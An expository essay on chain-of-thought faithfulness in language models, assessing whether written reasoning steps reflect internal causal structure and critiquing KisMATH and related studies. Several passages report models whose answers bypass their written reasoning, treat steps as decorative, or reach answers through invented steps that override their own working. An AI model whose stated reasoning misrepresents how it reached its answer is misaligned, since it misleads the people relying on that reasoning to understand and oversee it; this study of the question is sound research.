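# From causal paths in reasoning to latent causal structure: what the evidence on language models can show

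## The claim and four things it can mean

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. One of its questions is whether, when a language model writes out a solution step by step, anything inside the model has the same structure as the solution. Some researchers report that models follow the causal paths a solution lays out, and conclude that the models contain a matching causal structure.

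In *KisMATH*, Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025) drew graphs showing which expressions in a written solution derive from which, tested fifteen models against those graphs, and concluded that the models "internally realize structures similar to our graphs". That conclusion may not follow, because the solution is part of the model's input, and a model can respond to the links in a text without containing a copy of them. Different internal processes can also favour the same reasoning paths.

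### Language models in brief

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, digits) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It adds one token to the text and repeats the process. The model computes each prediction through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, for every position in the text, and the next layer computes new hidden states from these. Attention carries information between positions. For each position, the layer takes a weighted sum of information from that position and earlier ones, with weights determined by the hidden states.

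A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model produces before its answer. This text becomes input for everything the model generates afterward, including the answer. The question also remains in the input, so information can reach the answer through the written reasoning or bypass it.

### Causal models and a small example

Suppose a team scores 4 points in the first period of a game and 25% more in the second, and the problem is to find the total. A written solution has three steps: 25% of 4 is 1, the second-period score is 4+1=5, and the total is 4+5=9.

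A causal model of this problem has five variables and a function for each variable that depends on others:

- increase = percentage × first-period score
- second-period score = first-period score + increase
- total = first-period score + second-period score

In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) call this kind of function, which turns causes into effects, a causal mechanism, and they trace the name "mechanistic interpretability" back to that term. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect gives the dependency graph, in which no path leads back to its starting point. Arrows run from the percentage and the first-period score to the increase, from the increase and the first-period score to the second-period score, and from both scores to the total.

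An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and lets everything after it run as usual. Setting the second-period score to 7 makes the total 11 and leaves the increase at 1, because no arrow runs from the second-period score back to the increase.

A mediator is a variable through which one thing affects another, as the second-period score does between the first-period score and the total. *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning* (2022), which studies similar word problems, uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's definitions of effects. The total effect of one variable on another runs along all the directed paths between them, the direct effect runs only along the path with no variable in between, and the indirect effect passes through mediators. If the first-period score were 8 instead of 4, the total would rise from 9 to 18, a total effect of 9.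 If the second-period score stayed at 5 while the first-period score became 8, the total would be 13, a direct effect of 4. If the first-period score stayed at 4 in the final sum but the second-period score rose to 10, as it would if the first-period score were 8, the total would be 14, an indirect effect of 5. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect here because the last function is a plain sum, but they need not in other models.

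The same vocabulary describes the language model's own behaviour, with the question as cause, the written reasoning as mediator and the answer as effect. The two uses are easy to confuse. In the arithmetic, the total depends on the second-period score by definition, but experiments are needed to find out whether a model's answer depends on the written 5. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) distinguishes four arrangements. In a causal chain, the question leads to the reasoning and the reasoning to the answer. With a common cause, the question produces both, and the reasoning explains an answer that came about separately. Full connection combines these routes. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) describes the fourth arrangement, isolation, as an answer that depends on the question alone, through memorised pairs of questions and answers. In the 2024 study, a significant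 portion of the model and task pairs showed a common cause or full connection, both of which include a route from question to answer that bypasses the written reasoning.

Pearl also sorts causal questions into three levels. Association is about which values occur together when nobody interferes. In ordinary problems of this form with the percentage fixed at 25, a second-period score of 10 always comes with a total of 18, because the first-period score must be 8. Intervention is about what happens when somebody sets a value. If somebody sets the second-period score to 10 in the example, the total is 14, because the first-period score is still 4. A counterfactual is about a single case that has already occurred. If a model read this solution and answered 9, a counterfactual question would be what it would have answered on that run had the text shown a different number.

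Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many interpretability claims are a level or two stronger than their evidence supports. For example, if a small predictor can predict from a layer's hidden states whether a model will refuse a request, then refusal is decodable from that layer, but the layer may not compute the refusal. If changing the hidden states changes refusals, that supports a claim about that intervention under the conditions tested, but it doesn't show that anyone has found *the* refusal mechanism. Counterfactuals seem easier to test in networks than in most systems because researchers can rerun the same input with one alteration. But Joshi and colleagues point out that the result applies to that run, and extending it to other inputs requires a further model of how the outputs arise.

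### Four readings of the claim

Saha and colleagues state their claim in several ways. They ask in the title whether models have "knowledge" of implicit structures, place the structures inside the models in the abstract, and describe them in the conclusion as embedded in reasoning traces, which are text. The claim can mean at least four different things.

- Trace structure is a dependency graph that a reader can recover from the written reasoning, whoever wrote it. The three lines of the example have it: the 5 in "4+5=9" plainly comes from "4+1=5".
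- Dependence structure consists of the facts about which written steps change the model's answer when somebody alters or removes them. In the example, this covers whether the model's total moves when the written 5 changes, or the written 1.
- Implemented structure consists of internal states that play the roles of the graph's variables and influence one another as its arrows indicate. Some part of the hidden states would stand for the second-period score, would take its value from the parts standing for the first-period score and the increase, and would in turn help to fix the total.
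- Represented structure is information about the graph itself, held by the model in a form it can use. The model would carry the information that the total depends on the second-period score, and could draw on it to pick out, say, which lines need redoing after a correction to the percentage.

A textbook solution has trace structure even though no model produced it. Similarly, the graphs in *KisMATH* come from solutions that OpenAI's o3 wrote and that the fifteen tested models then received as input. Even when a model writes orderly working itself, its answer may not depend on that working. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had twelve models fill in a checklist, query or execution trace from which a fixed rule yields the correct decision. They then edited the entries and asked for the decision again. On a fact-checking task, the models' decisions agreed with their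 own checklists in about 72% of cases on average, but agreed with the checklist both before and after the edit in only about 49%. For the largest model, on a task of predicting code output, the figures were 74% and 16%. Somov and colleagues conclude that such structures work as "influential context rather than stable causal mediators". This fragility largely disappeared when an external tool did the last computation, so part of it may come from difficulty applying the rule.

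Dependence can also exist without implementation. A vast lookup table could have a row for every possible solution to this kind of problem, including altered solutions. Given the text with a 7 in place of the 5, it would return 11, and it would respond to every other edit as the graph predicts. Yet nothing in it would represent the second-period score. Real language models are far too small to be such tables for arithmetic in general, but the example shows a limit of editing the text, which measures the text's influence on the answer without establishing what happens between the two.

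Conversely, a model can in practice have an intermediate step that it never writes down. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) asked the model Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of the country in which a named city lies, without the country ever appearing in writing. At one place in the network, Merin replaced the component of the hidden state that carried the country with the component from another problem. The answer followed this replacement 79 percentage points more often than it followed a random one. At the last token of the prompt, a probe (a small predictor trained on hidden states) could still read the country with at least 92% accuracy from the twelfth layer on, but replacing the entire hidden state at that token changed nothing. A value can therefore be present in a hidden state without being used there. A value that a probe reads can also be an artefact of the inputs, since Merin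 found that every token varied in the prompt left a trace at the prompt's end. A probe that reads "5" from a model working on the example might be combining traces of the 4 and the 25%, even if the model has no state for the second-period score.

A calculator can implement a structure without representing it. Suppose an engineer wires one for this single type of problem, with a register for each quantity and connections that follow the arrows. The calculator implements the structure by construction, but its registers store only numbers. None of them records that the total depends on the second-period score, because that dependence is in the wiring, which the calculator cannot read. A diagram of the graph on paper, by contrast, records every arrow but computes nothing. Philosophers disagree about how much a system must do with a structure before it counts as representing it.

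### Changing the 5 to a 7

One small edit separates several of these possibilities. It changes the second line of the solution to "4+1=7" and leaves the question alone. The text stops after that line, and the system supplies the total. A system that computes along the graph adds 4 and 7 and answers 11. One that has solved the problem from the question answers 9. A system that the edit merely disrupts becomes uncertain and spreads its probability over many numbers, without favoring 11 in particular. *KisMATH* instead hides the line and records a rise in uncertainty, which cannot distinguish disruption from the loss of a value that the system was using.

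Without the edit, the graph-follower and the question-solver both answer 9, so correct answers can't distinguish them. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, make this point with two rules that agree on the original task but give different answers after an edit. They also found that, on 1,000 arithmetic problems, the model GLM-5.3 responded appropriately to an edit more often among the problems it had answered correctly than among all of them, by 7.4 percentage points. A researcher who keeps only the correct solutions will overstate how closely that model follows its written steps.

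Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, ran essentially this test on GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. They prepared 256 worked additions of three-digit numbers, swapped a digit at one step and checked the next number the model produced. That number matched the edit 39.3% of the time on average. Near the end of the chain, where the model only had to copy the finished sum, it copied the altered sum about half the time and gave the original one otherwise.

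An answer of 11 is good evidence of dependence on the written number but, as the lookup table shows, not yet of implementation. The answer does not even show that the model needed the written step. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) includes ten problems that two versions of a model solved unaided. When given a worked solution ending in a wrong answer, one version repeated the wrong answer on all ten problems and the other on seven.

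The answer 9 is harder to interpret. The model may have settled the answer early, and Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) ask whether the answer is already fixed before the chain of thought begins. But "4+1" is still in the text, so a system that computes along the graph could redo that sum, get 5 and arrive at 9 by the route the test was supposed to rule out. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, altered numbers in correct solutions and found that models sometimes mentioned the error before recovering and sometimes recovered without mentioning it. GPT-4 recovered most often when the right number already appeared earlier in the text, and least often when the wrong one appeared twice. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports a related difficulty with longer chains, which are so redundant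 that a model can lose an important step and rebuild the answer from the others.

Kang and colleagues let their model continue writing after the edit and labelled 60 of the continuations by hand. The model explicitly corrected the error in 73.3% of them and carried it through in 3.3%. In the rest, it reached the right answer through invented steps or by overriding its own working. They note that even the explicit corrections are ambiguous, because a clash with an answer the model had already computed could have prompted them.

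The edit can also change the process under study. For one step of the addition, Kang and colleagues forced the model to use attention patterns recorded on unedited problems. The share of answers that followed the edit rose from 21.1% to 73.3%. So some of the models that answer 9 might have used the written 5 if nobody had edited it.

To test for implemented structure, a researcher edits the network's hidden state instead of the text. The researcher leaves the 5 in the text and changes the part of the hidden state that supposedly represents the second-period score so that it corresponds to 7. The prediction is again 11.

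## Experiments on graphs drawn from written reasoning

In *KisMATH*, Saha and colleagues hide parts of a written solution from a model and measure how its prediction of the answer changes. They also measure the probability the model assigns to the expressions on the paths of the solution's graph.

### Building the graphs

The dataset has 1,671 mathematics problems: 983 arithmetic word problems from GSM8K, 384 harder problems from MATH500, and 304 from AIME, an American mathematics competition. OpenAI's o3 wrote a solution to each, following instructions to put every step on its own line and write every expression in standard notation. Saha and colleagues kept only the solutions with correct answers. Earlier researchers had annotated such graphs by hand, for 27, 30 and 10 solutions, and the new method automates most of the work.

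A program picks out every number and formula in the question, the solution and the answer. It then searches backward from the answer for expressions that match it. Two expressions match if they are identical or share a part, so "4" matches "4+5". The program repeats the search from each match until only the question is left, drops anything with no link to the question, and reverses the arrows to run from question to answer. In about 10% of cases only the answer survived, and the researchers repaired the text by hand, for example by changing "4+5 is 9" to "4+5=9".

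Two expressions can share a part without one being derived from the other. In the example of the two scores, "25% × 4 = 1" and "4+5=9" both contain a 4, so the rule links them. The causal model has no such arrow, because the increase affects the total only through the second-period score. On AIME the rule produces an average of 567 arrows among 51 expressions, about 11 per expression. Few steps in a competition solution use that many earlier results, so many of the arrows probably reflect only repeated symbols.

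Saha and colleagues took the longest paths from question to answer in each graph, five per problem on GSM8K and ten on the other datasets. The average path has about 6 expressions on GSM8K and 11 on AIME.

*Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) also treats written steps as variables in a causal model, with the language model supplying the functions that connect them. It assumes that the chain of thought reflects the causal graph. The *KisMATH* experiments test whether something like that assumption is true.

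### Hiding the expressions

The fifteen tested models have between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters and come from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. Saha and colleagues gave each model the question and o3's solution, then used attention suppression, a technique from *Thought Anchors* (2025), in which Bogdan, Macar and colleagues traced links between sentences in reasoning text. Suppression leaves the chosen tokens out of attention's weighted sums at every layer, so no information can flow from them to the rest of the text. Saha and colleagues report that Bogdan and colleagues also tried adding up attention weights, which they judged an unreliable guide to causes, and sampling many continuations of the text, which takes too much computation for fine-grained graphs.

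The main outcome is the entropy of the model's prediction for the first token of the answer:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Here p(v) is the probability of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Entropy is 0 when one token has probability 1 and log n when n tokens each have probability 1/n.

Hiding every reasoning expression in the graph raised the average entropy for all fifteen models on all three sets, with p-values below 10⁻¹². On GSM8K, the entropy distributions before and after hiding hardly overlapped. The effect was smaller on the other two sets, and smallest for Llama 3.3 70B on AIME. Hiding the expressions on a single path also raised entropy.

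In a further experiment, the researchers compared hiding these expressions with hiding everything else in the solution. They counted how often the model's top choice for the first token of the answer changed. On GSM8K it changed in 70.9% of cases on average when the expressions were missing, and in 10.3% when only the expressions remained. Four of the larger models illustrate the range:

| Model | GSM8K entropy, before → after hiding expressions | GSM8K answers changed: expressions hidden / rest hidden | AIME entropy, before → after hiding expressions | AIME answers changed: expressions hidden / rest hidden |
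|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0004 → 0.27 | 49.6% / 10.6% | 0.002 → 0.22 | 22% / 38% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.002 → 1.02 | 39.0% / 0.7% | 0.01 → 0.43 | 13% / 12% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0002 → 0.91 | 62.3% / 1.6% | 0.09 → 0.35 | 21% / 27% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 0.02 → 3.92 | 84.5% / 0.9% | 0.04 → 1.77 | 30% / 12% |

These results are good evidence that the models use the numbers in the solution, which is a kind of dependence structure, but much weaker evidence that they use them as the graph's arrows describe. The program builds the graph outward from the answer, so the graph includes nearly every expression in which the answer appears. Hiding those expressions therefore hides the finished answer as well as the steps toward it. A model that ignored all the working and copied the last number in the solution would lose its answer when the expressions were hidden and keep it when the prose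 was hidden, which is the pattern on GSM8K. Deleting the numbers would hurt performance on nearly any account of how models do arithmetic.

Entropy is also an awkward outcome measure because it doesn't show which answer the model moves to, and it can miss changes altogether. Gemma 3 27B changed its answer on about half of the GSM8K problems, but its average entropy rose only to 0.27. If entropy is measured with natural logarithms, that is equivalent to choosing among about 1.3 equally likely tokens, so the model seems often to have switched to another answer with some confidence. For DeepSeek R1 70B, the equivalent is about 50 tokens, which looks more like a breakdown.

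The contrast between hiding expressions and hiding prose mostly disappears on the harder AIME problems. Averaged over the fifteen models, the first token of the answer changed in about 38% of MATH500 cases with the expressions hidden and 29% with the prose hidden, compared with 32% and 30% on AIME. Saha and colleagues suggest that solutions to harder problems depend on the connecting prose, which specifies how the expressions relate. But the first token on AIME stayed the same about two thirds of the time without the expressions that supposedly carry the reasoning. Some of this agreement may come from memorization, since the AIME problems and answers are public, and some may be chance matches on the first digit.

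### Ranking the paths

The claim about internal structure rests mainly on another measurement. For a path through the reasoning expressions r₁, r₂, …, rₘ, Saha and colleagues compute:

P(path) = P(r₁ | all text before r₁) × P(r₂ | all text before r₂) × … × P(rₘ | all text before rₘ)

An expression with several tokens contributes the product of their probabilities. The researchers point out that calculating the true probability of moving along the path would instead require summing over everything the model could have written in between. So they compare each path with random paths that have the same number of tokens and come from the same solution, but avoid the expressions in the graph. A path's rank is the share of random paths with a lower probability.

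Apart from Llama 3.3 70B on AIME, every model had a spike at the 100th percentile on every set, so many graph paths were more probable than all the random paths drawn for comparison. Some models also had a second, bell-shaped group of paths with lower ranks. Saha and colleagues take the spike as a sign that models favour the paths in their graphs.

The formula makes little use of the graph, though. Each factor depends on all the text before its expression, including text with no arrow to that expression. The arrows only determine which expressions go into the product. A different set of arrows that put the same expressions on a path would give that path the same probability, so the score gives no reason to prefer the proposed graph to these alternatives.

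The comparison is also uneven because the random paths contain a different kind of text from the real ones. They avoid the graph's expressions, so they are mostly prose, which usually allows more continuations. A new line could open with "So", "Then" or "Next", while "4+1=" has one sensible continuation. Saha and colleagues write that the ranking controls for length, token frequency and similar differences, but the random paths match the real ones only in length and source.

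An invented calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a program keeps no record of what derives from what. It gives a probability of 0.9 to any number that repeats an earlier one, 0.95 to half of the words in the prose, such as "is" and "the", and 0.2 to the other half, where several words would fit. A path of four repeated numbers has a probability of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. A random path of four words has a higher probability only if all four are predictable (0.95⁴, or about 0.81), because a single unpredictable word lowers it to about 0.17. Only one random path in 16 has four predictable words, so the number path outranks about 94% of them. For paths of eight tokens, only one random path in 256 ranks higher, so the number path outranks more than 99%. Longer paths therefore rank near the 100th percentile even though the program has no dependency graph. If the random paths were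 made of repeated numbers from elsewhere in the solution, they would all tie with the real path.

Some of the reported probabilities suggest that real paths are similarly easy to predict. For Qwen 3 32B on AIME, the average log-probability of a path was −0.0098, which corresponds to a probability of about 99% for the whole path. The model can predict almost everything on such a path from the preceding text. Many of the expressions repeat an earlier one or give the result of a calculation whose terms have just appeared.

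The paths also come from text that o3 wrote. A model can assign very high probability to "5" after "4+1=" regardless of who wrote the line. High probability along a path therefore means that the model can easily follow the solution, but it doesn't show that the model would have taken the same steps to reach the answer.

Saha and colleagues also weaken the abstract's claim about internal structures in the section that reports the ranking, where they write that the spike hints at a structure "implicitly realized in CoT traces". That structure is in the written traces, and the program that drew the graphs had already found it without using any of the fifteen models.

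### Controls that would help

The simplest improvement would be to compare expressions on a path with other expressions in the same solution that match them in type, length, and how often and how recently their numbers had appeared. Long solutions contain checks and side calculations that could provide these matches. If the path expressions still had higher probabilities, copying and the gap between numbers and prose would no longer explain the result.

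A researcher could test the arrows by shuffling them while keeping the expressions fixed, then checking whether the original graph predicts the model's behaviour better than the shuffled ones. The path score can't make this comparison, for the reason given above, but a score based on hiding single expressions could. In the example, hiding "25% of 4 is 1" should make the 1 in "4+1" harder to predict, but should affect "4+5=9" much less while "4+1=5" is still visible. A shuffled graph would predict effects between other pairs of expressions.

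The most informative control changes a value so that researchers can predict the new answer, as in the change from 5 to 7. Saha and colleagues cite a reason to avoid it. Tan (2023) edited hand-drawn graphs of GSM8K solutions and found that models often used the context to correct the resulting error. Hiding a number introduces no false statement for the model to correct, but researchers then can't predict a specific new answer.

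Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, came close to this control by changing hidden states and leaving the text alone. Their problems are short chains such as "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?", and the model writes out each step before answering. While Qwen2.5-7B worked on one problem, they replaced its hidden states for one equation, four layers at a time, with those from another problem. They counted a replacement as successful if the model then gave the other problem's answer. Over 2,000 test problems, replacements within the written steps could change the final answer to the other problem's, while replacements within the question had little effect.

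The successful replacements were also close to the text they changed. To change the 5 in "B=5", the researchers had to intervene in that equation or in the written "B=2+3" just before it. Intervening in the original "B=2+3" in the question had almost no effect. This result fits the dependency graph better than any result in *KisMATH*. It also fits a simpler rule, that the model looks up the latest mention of a variable, and Kudo and colleagues describe the pattern as a bias toward recent text. Their chains follow a fixed format in which the latest relevant mention is nearly always the step that the graph gives as the dependency. Distinguishing the two explanations would require solutions in which the most recent mention is the wrong one to use.

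### The whole chain as a mediator

An older line of work treats the whole chain of thought as a single mediator between question and answer, leaving out the links between steps. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, from 2024, uses two tests to classify each pairing of model and task as a causal chain, common cause, full connection or isolation. One test keeps the instruction fixed and replaces numbers in the model's reasoning with random ones, or negates some statements in a logic problem. The other keeps the reasoning fixed and rewords the instruction or adds a false hint about the answer. If accuracy changes significantly, the researchers draw an arrow to the answer from whichever part they changed.

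For GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, random numbers in the reasoning cut accuracy from 74.2% to 1.8%, and correct worked solutions raised it to 100%. Changes to the instruction made no significant difference, so this pair of model and task counts as a causal chain. When the same model added long numbers, random numbers in the reasoning cut accuracy only from 78.2% to 76.4%, while a false hint in the instruction cut it to 22.8%. Of 24 pairs of models and tasks, 4 counted as causal chains, 5 as common cause, 10 as full connection and 5 as isolation.

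*Correlation or Causation* (2025), by the same group, extends the work to reasoning models, which produce a long stretch of "thinking" before their visible steps. On three-digit multiplication, putting random numbers in DeepSeek-R1's visible steps lowered its accuracy from 99.0% to 65.2%, while putting random content in its thinking, with the visible steps held fixed, lowered it only to 98.8%. Overall, 19 of 30 pairs were causal chains for reasoning models (63%), compared with 9 of 30 for ordinary models (30%). DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, the two models trained with reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, each reached 83%. Three smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's text reached 50%, no more than the best ordinary model.

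These classifications can change from one study to another. The 2024 and 2025 studies have 24 model-task pairs in common, and 7 of them have different labels, including four of the six for Llama 2 70B. GPT-4 on GSM8K is classified as a causal chain in the 2024 study but as isolation in the 2025 study, where random numbers in its working lowered accuracy only from 94.6% to 93.2%. This may be partly because the studies used somewhat different arithmetic problems. The method also turns each result into a yes or no at a significance threshold, so a modest change in an effect can move a pair into another category.

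The label "isolation" is also too strong, because it implies that the model memorised its answers. A model that stays accurate when its working is full of random numbers may instead have recomputed the answer from the question, or noticed and corrected the bad numbers. When accuracy collapses, the answer clearly depends on the text, but the studies do not record whether the wrong answers are the ones that follow from the altered working.

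### Patching one layer at a time

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, look for the same dependence inside the network. They run a model on two prompts, one with reasoning text and one without. At one layer, they replace the hidden states at the reasoning positions with states from the run without reasoning, and they record how far the log-probability of a reference answer drops. They then do the same at an equal number of random positions elsewhere in the prompt. If D is the first drop and C the second, the CoT Mediation Index at that layer is:

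CMI = max(0, D − C) / (D + C)

The index is set to 0 when both drops are negligible, and a minimum denominator keeps small drops from inflating it. The index is 0.5 if D is 0.6 and C is 0.2, and 0 if the random positions matter as much as the reasoning.

On 20 yes-or-no questions from the StrategyQA dataset, the average over layers was 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, 0.0065 for the much larger Phi-4, 0.0014 for Qwen3-8B, and exactly 0 for Qwen3-4B. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues conclude that training for reasoning increases reliance on the written reasoning more than size does, and that some models largely bypass the written reasoning.

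This does not necessarily contradict Saha and colleagues, who changed Qwen 3 8B's answers on 53.7% of GSM8K problems by hiding the expressions, because the interventions differ in reach. Attention suppression cuts the expressions off at every layer, while a patch at a single layer does not remove information that later positions have already picked up at earlier layers. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues acknowledge this and say that an index near 0 may indicate bypass but does not establish it.

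Their prompts are a more serious problem. On StrategyQA, the "reasoning" consists of facts, sub-questions and evidence supplied by the dataset, so the index measures the model's use of background material it did not write. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, almost all values were near 0, but the prompts contain no reasoning to bypass, only the phrase "Let's think step by step". The GSM8K test does use worked solutions, and the index ranged from 0 to 0.868 over 20 problems, but the only model tested was DialoGPT-large, which is built for conversation. The results also list identical values for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B in every column, which may be a copying error. The index is a reasonable idea, but these results provide little evidence of how far current models rely on their own written reasoning.

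*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compares the internal features (recurring patterns of activity) that a model uses when it answers directly with those it uses when it reasons in text. Removing the features common to both modes had similarly large effects in each. Removing features active only during written reasoning added nothing to the effect. The computation that matters may therefore be much the same with or without the text. Or the common features may carry information both modes need, such as the subject of the question, so that removing them would impair both.

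### Steps that make little difference

In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025), Zhao, Sun and colleagues measure how much individual reasoning steps affect a model's confidence in its answer. They cut the chain off after a step, prompt the model for its final result, and compare its confidence in the answer with the step intact and with the step's numbers shifted by small random amounts. They make this comparison twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with those steps altered too. The step's True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two effects.

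The second comparison is meant to catch steps that duplicate earlier work. Suppose a solution ends with a check that repeats the correct result. Altering the check might lower the model's confidence only from 0.95 to 0.93 if the earlier steps are intact, but from 0.80 to 0.10 if they have been altered, because the check may then be all that keeps the answer right. The score is the average of the two drops, 0.36, whereas a test that altered only the check would give 0.02 and miss its contribution.

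Even so, most steps scored close to 0. For a Qwen-2.5 model on AIME problems, the mean score was about 0.03, only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3, and 2.3% scored above 0.7. About 12% of the steps in which the model checked its own work scored below 0.005. Zhao and colleagues call low-scoring steps decorative and conclude that most of the written reasoning contributes little to the answer.

That conclusion is compatible with a large effect from hiding all the expressions at once. If a result appears in several lines, a model may hardly respond to a change in one of them and still need at least one. The second comparison does not fully solve this, since a single intact line may not outweigh many altered ones. The perturbations are also small, so if the model corrects them, a step it normally uses will look decorative. The low scores do count against the idea that the model goes through every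 written step in turn, as it would if each expression on a *KisMATH* path were a necessary link.

They also seem to conflict with Kudo and colleagues' finding that written reasoning faithfully reflects the computation. The tasks explain much of the difference. Kudo and colleagues used short arithmetic chains that contain few spare steps and are designed so that the model needs to write its working. AIME solutions are long and include restatements, checks and abandoned attempts.

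Zhao and colleagues then changed how much a model relies on a step. They took the average difference in hidden states between high-scoring and low-scoring steps and added it to the hidden states of a faulty step the model had been ignoring. The model then often followed the step's errors. Subtracting the difference often made the model disregard a faulty step that had misled it. Adding the difference raised the model's attention to the step, and subtracting it lowered it. Whether an answer relies on a written step therefore depends partly on the model's internal state, so the same words can affect the answer in one run and hardly affect it in another.

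### When the test changes the mechanism

An experimenter can alter that state by accident. Kang and colleagues suspected that GPT-OSS-20B was detecting their edits to its additions and adjusting to them, so they examined one step by changing the hidden states at a single layer at a time. The model mostly gave the altered sum when they made the change between layers 5 and 19, and mostly gave the original sum when they made it earlier or later. They explain this by proposing that the early layers check the text for inconsistencies, so a change introduced after this check goes undetected.

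This fits their finding that the model followed the edit 73.3% of the time when the researchers imposed attention patterns from unedited problems, compared with 21.1% when its attention was free to adjust. When they imposed patterns from other edited problems, it followed the edit only 14.7% of the time. Whether freezing attention makes the model follow an edit therefore depends on whether the pattern comes from a run in which something looked wrong.

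The same edit to the same step can thus make the written number look mostly irrelevant or mostly decisive. Even if 73.3% reflects the model's ordinary attention, it can't be assumed to be the true figure, because that condition is also artificial. It combines an altered number with attention patterns from different problems. Kang and colleagues conclude that results under intervention need not reveal the mechanism at work in an undisturbed run. They studied one simple task that the model can often do without writing anything down, and dependence on the text may be steadier on tasks the model can't do without written working.

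Because of this finding, studies that alter numbers and see little change, including those that led to the labels "isolation" and "decorative", may underestimate how much models normally use their written steps. Attention suppression introduces no error for a model to detect, but it leaves conspicuous gaps, and a model may respond by relying on the question instead. According to Saha and colleagues, Bogdan and colleagues hold that suppression does not push models problematically far from normal operation. But Bogdan's group worked with sentences, while the AIME experiment in *KisMATH* removes an average of about 38 expressions at once.

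## Reading a reasoning graph out of hidden states

Experiments on written steps measure how the text affects the answer but show little about the model's computation in between. Some researchers therefore look for a reasoning graph in the hidden states, usually with probes.

### How a probe works

To build a probe for the second-period score in the earlier example, a researcher runs a model on many problems of that kind, records the hidden state at one layer and position each time, and pairs it with the correct score. A linear probe predicts the score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. Training adjusts these weights until the predictions fit, and leaves the model unchanged. If the probe then does well on new problems, the hidden states contain enough information for a weighted sum to recover the score.

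The model may still never have computed the score, because the probe can compute it from traces of the problem's inputs. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. The labels in these tasks are random, so the network can't have learned them and any success must come from the probe. Jin and Rinard point out in *Latent Causal Probing* (2024) that on some tasks probes have done about as well with random labels as with real ones.

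Ravichander and colleagues separately objected that networks also encode properties their task does not require. In a recent example, Merin's probe could decode the country at the last token, where the model did not use it.

### Turning proofs into graphs

*From Chains to DAGs* (Zhong, He and Mesgarani, 2026) uses probes to look for the dependency graph. Its main dataset, ProofWriter, consists of small "theories" (facts and rules in simple English), each with a statement to judge and a proof. In one theory, Fiona is cold, and the statement to prove is that Fiona is nice. Under the rules, cold people are green, green people are young, people who are both green and young are smart, smart people are red, and people who are both green and red are nice. Each statement in the proof becomes a node, and arrows run from the premises of each rule application to its conclusion. "Fiona is green" therefore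 has arrows to "Fiona is young", "Fiona is smart" and "Fiona is nice".

The researchers trained probes for three properties of these graphs:

- Depth is a statement's place in the proof, based on its longest path to the final conclusion. "Fiona is cold" has depth 0, "Fiona is green" has depth 1, and "Fiona is nice" has depth 5.
- Distance is the length of the longest path between two statements. It is 4 between "Fiona is green" and "Fiona is nice", even though an arrow also joins them directly.
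- Adjacency is whether an arrow joins two statements, in either direction.

For each statement, the model receives the whole theory followed by that statement, and the researchers average the hidden states over the statement's tokens to get a vector z. The depth probe computes w · z, where w is a list of learned weights, and its training rewards it for giving deeper statements higher values. The other two probes work on pairs of statements u and v. Each applies its own weights to the differences between their vectors:

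score(u, v) = w · |z_u − z_v|

To rebuild a graph, the researchers point each possible arrow from the statement with the lower predicted depth to the one with the higher. They keep the most probable outgoing arrow from every statement except the deepest, and add an arrow between any other pair whose predicted distance is small enough and predicted adjacency is high enough. The resulting graph has no cycles only because the procedure rules them out.

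In Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers, all three scores rose through the early layers, peaked together in a broad band of intermediate layers and then declined slightly. Zhong and colleagues plot the peak scores but don't give their values. In one example, the graph rebuilt from layer 22 contained five of the six correct arrows and few wrong ones. The pattern was similar in other model families and on GSM8K, where GPT-5 mini extracted the graphs from worked solutions.

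Three baselines did much worse. One gave the model each statement without the theory. Another replaced the hidden states with simple features of the words. The third shuffled the correct depths, distances and adjacencies before training the probe, and it scored close to chance. These comparisons are good evidence that the hidden states carry information about how a statement relates to the theory around it.

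### How much of the graph is only an ordering

It is less clear that the probes recover arrows. The test set has 6,026 pairs of statements whose depths differ by one, and arrows join 5,425 of them, or 90%. For larger differences in depth, the share is between 8% and 11%. A program given only each statement's depth could draw an arrow wherever two depths differed by one. About 90% of the arrows it drew would be correct, and it would find 82% of all the arrows, for an F1 score (a combination of these two figures) of about 0.86. This calculation pools the graphs and assumes perfect depths, so it isn't directly comparable with the scores Zhong and colleagues plot. But it shows that an ordering of the statements determines most of the graph in this dataset, and none of the three baselines tests for that.

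A fairer test would compare pairs with the same difference in depth. Zhong and colleagues measured adjacency separately for each difference, but they rescaled each group's scores so that its worst layer scored 0 and its best scored 1. Their plot therefore shows which layers score best for each group, but not how high those layers scored before rescaling.

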